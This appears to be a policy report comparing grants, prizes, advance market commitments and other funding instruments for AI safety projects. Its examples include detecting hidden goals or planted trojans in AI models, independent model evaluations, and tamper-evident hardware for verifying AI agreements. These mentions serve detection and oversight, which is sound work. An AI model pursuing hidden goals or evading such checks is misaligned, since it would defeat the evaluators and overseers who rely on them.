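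Economists disagree about how early in a product's development to promise a market for it. In advice published by the Center for Global Development, Dissanayake and Camps Adrogué say they think an advance market commitment (AMC) makes sense when companies already have the technical ability to develop and mass-produce the product. Kremer has proposed AMCs for vaccines that nobody has yet invented. *How Big Should a Pull Incentive Be?*, also published by the Center, works out an AMC for a vaccine to reduce methane from livestock, although it gives each attempt only a 3 percent chance of success. The pneumonia vaccine supports Dissanayake and Camps Adrogué's view, because an AMC helped to supply it but not to invent it. Using AMCs for products that are further from being invented remains largely untested.

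The methane example also shows how much a long wait for payment can add to the amount donors must commit. A 70 percent chance of at least one vaccine would take about 40 attempts at $1.8 million each, or roughly $70 million of research. Donors would have to commit about $700 million, largely because firms would wait years for their money.

People disagree about how well prizes work. Challenge Works (2026), which runs prizes, calls them a proven tool, but Williams found very little evidence in 2012, and a later review by Rethink Priorities, a research organization, found little quantitative evidence. In one of the better studies, which covers a century of English farming competitions, doubling the prize money was associated with 4 percent more high-quality patents in the chosen field, and an extra medal with about 20 percent more. Money mattered more in a ten-day experiment with over 500 programmers,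 where a $1,000 cash prize nearly doubled performance. Recognition might therefore add a lot to an AI safety prize, but it probably can't replace funding for a year's work.

### The instruments compared

Each cell gives the conditions under which the instrument works best.

| Instrument | Can success be specified and tested? | Does the funder know who could do it? | Will anyone buy the result? | Spending before the first result | Speed of the target |
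|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research grant | Not yet | Yes, or it can judge applicants | Not necessary | Usually under $1m | Moderate, with short grants |
| Programme under a director | Partly; the director can revise targets | It knows a good director and several teams | Not at first, but somebody must adopt the result | Millions per team, in stages | Fast |
| Focused research organization (FRO) | The final goal is clear | It knows one strong team | Not necessary, but somebody must maintain the result | $20m to $50m in total | Slow, or AI progress makes the tool more useful |
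| Prize | Yes | No, and many could try | Not necessary for a demonstration | Little, unless the sponsor pays part early | Slow enough for the test to stay relevant |
| AMC | Yes, with an independent judge | No, but capable companies exist | Yes, at the subsidised price | Large, if companies can raise the money | Slow |
| Subsidised AI access | Not necessary | It can check who the users are | Not necessary | Mostly AI or computing costs | Fast, if users can switch models |
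| Investment | Customers can judge the product | It knows good founders | Yes, at a profit | Any amount that later sales can repay | Fast, if the company keeps its protective purpose |

### A new interpretability method

A research group with an idea for detecting hidden goals inside an AI model should get a small research grant that includes computing power. Researchers can partly test a detection method on rules planted in a model, like the trojans in the 2023 contest, but a method that finds these might still miss a goal that arose by accident in training. If a first attempt costs $300,000, a funder with $3 million can support ten groups without guessing which group is right.

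A $3 million prize would probably waste much of the money, because the judges would have no reliable test and the groups would have a reason to keep early results secret.

A prize based on planted rules would become a good way to attract more teams if success with planted rules predicted success with ordinary models. A funder could test this by ranking ten methods by how many planted rules they find, ranking them again by how many real flaws they help developers discover, and checking whether the two rankings largely agree.

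### A formally verified network firewall

Proof checkers and professional attackers can test a water company's firewall, but someone first has to decide which messages it should let through, then revise that decision as engineers learn how the company works. A programme run by a director allows such revisions. In ARIA's call, Ammann leaves the target open, asking for the most ambitious security-critical systems that teams can verify today. Few teams have the skills for this work, which is another reason to pay for it in advance.

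Setting up a $40 million FRO to build one firewall would be a mistake. If it spent its first year hiring, the length of software tasks that AI can complete would grow about tenfold in that time on METR's trend, and AI would already be doing the work of many of the new staff when they started.

A fixed reward for each verified component would be better than a programme if several water companies agreed on a specification and outside teams showed they could meet it cheaply with ordinary AI models. The funder could then spend most of its money on installation and maintenance.

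### An independent evaluation service

A service that tests AI models has to be ready whenever a developer finishes a new one, so it needs a steady income. A philanthropic funder should therefore start with general support for about three years. The funder already knows some candidates, such as METR and SecureBio, and can check their quality by sending them models with planted dangerous abilities and counting how many of those abilities they find.

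AI companies pay for evaluations, but a service that depends on their fees may lose customers after a harsh report. IFP notes that outsiders can't be confident that a published result came from the model in question, or that the developer hasn't changed the model since. A grant can pay for careful records and for staff who are free to publish unfavorable results.

A philanthropic investment would be a poor use of money here. Private investors have already put $80 million into Irregular, so a foundation's stake in a similar company would probably add little. Such a company would also have to please the developers it tests to make a profit.

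Contracts could replace most of the grant if somebody other than the developers paid for evaluations. Dissanayake and Camps Adrogué think public purchasing rules can change suppliers' behaviour when the government is a large enough customer. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) recommends that Britain's defence ministry help grow a trusted market in AI assurance. If the ministry chose and paid the evaluator for every important model it bought, a service that costs $5 million a year to run could support itself with 20 evaluations a year at $250,000 each. Until a buyer commits to that many, the service will need grants.

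### Tamper-evident hardware for AI agreements

IFP recommends either a DARPA-style programme or an FRO for this hardware. It warns against unconnected academic grants, which it expects to produce slow, scattered work with little relevance to the newest chips. A programme can compare competing approaches, while an FRO can develop a single approach faster.

The programme looks better for now, because researchers haven't settled on a design. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates tamper-evident chips as highly feasible within one to five years. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) lists tamper-proof enclosures alongside methods that monitor the network traffic between chips. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a design that relies on guards and inspections as well as seals, and that could in principle use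 off-the-shelf parts in existing data centres. A director could fund a prototype of each and have the same team try to break them all.

Some of this work has begun. Longview Philanthropy expected to award between $2 million and $10 million for designs and prototypes through its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*. That is enough to start a comparison but well short of IFP's $30 million programme. According to a job advertisement by jonathan h, the company TamperSec develops enclosures to prevent the theft of AI models, among other things. Since AI companies have their own reasons to buy that protection, public money would add more by paying for evidence that would convince a rival state.

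A large purchase commitment for enclosures would be premature because governments might end up with thousands of devices that no agreement requires. Also, a seal only reveals tampering, so it achieves little unless someone is prepared to act on the evidence.

A signed agreement on what evidence each side would accept would supply both a specification and committed buyers. An AMC could then pay manufacturers to build capacity. If the off-the-shelf design survived a serious attack, governments might not need an AMC and could simply buy the parts.

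### Using one instrument to prepare the next

A grant can produce the test that a prize needs, and a prize can produce the working prototypes that make a purchase commitment reasonable.

| Step | What it produces | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | A test and a draft specification | Judges reward promising ideas, or the rules demand something nobody can build |
| Prize | Prototypes that pass the test | Buyers promise money for a product that may be many years away |
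| Purchase commitment | Factories, and products in use | The prototype works but few people adopt it |

ARIA is following the early part of this sequence in Scaling Trust, its programme on secure interaction between AI agents. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* lists short exploratory projects that ran from December 2025 to February 2026, some on how to design a testing arena. ARIA then offered up to £10 million for a contractor to build the arena, according to Innovate UK Business Connect. AI agents will run small businesses there, making payments and operating machines. The strongest teams will share a prize pool of several million pounds.

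The grant for a test is the cheapest step and probably the most tempting to skip. Suppose a government wants to order $60 million of chip monitors, and its specification has a one-in-three chance of containing a serious loophole. Ordering immediately would waste an average of $20 million on monitors that don't protect anyone. A $2 million grant to attackers who would find such a loophole four times in five would cut this expected waste to $4 million. The ELK contest had no such test, so its judges had to invent counterexamples as the entries came in.

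Funders more often skip the last step, which is getting the results adopted. HACMS produced a drone that professional attackers couldn't take over, and the AI Cyber Challenge produced systems that repaired real software. Neither led quickly to wide adoption, because nobody had promised to buy or maintain the results.

A funder can also combine push and pull in one offer. In Statecraft's interview *How to Shape a Market*, Snyder says pull funding should supplement grants, not replace them. A team with a one-in-four chance of success on a $10 million project needs a $40 million reward to break even. A $6 million grant lowers that to $16 million and reduces the most the team can lose from $10 million to $4 million. On the same terms, a team with a one-in-twenty chance would still expect to lose $3.2 million, so it should still stay away, but it would have no reason to if the grant covered the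 whole cost.

The form of the reward affects how much money the funder has to set aside. If five teams each have an independent one-in-four chance of succeeding, promising each of them $40 million requires the funder to set aside $200 million. A single pot of $66 million, divided equally among the teams that succeed, gives every team the same expected income. The funder spends $50 million on average either way.

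If each step took two years, a full sequence could take six, which is too slow for much of AI security. ARIA saves time by funding tools while the contractor builds the arena, at the risk that some tools won't suit the final rules. A funder can also skip a step that somebody has already done. Reusable respirators exist and laboratories know how to test them, so a government that wants a stockpile can place an order now.
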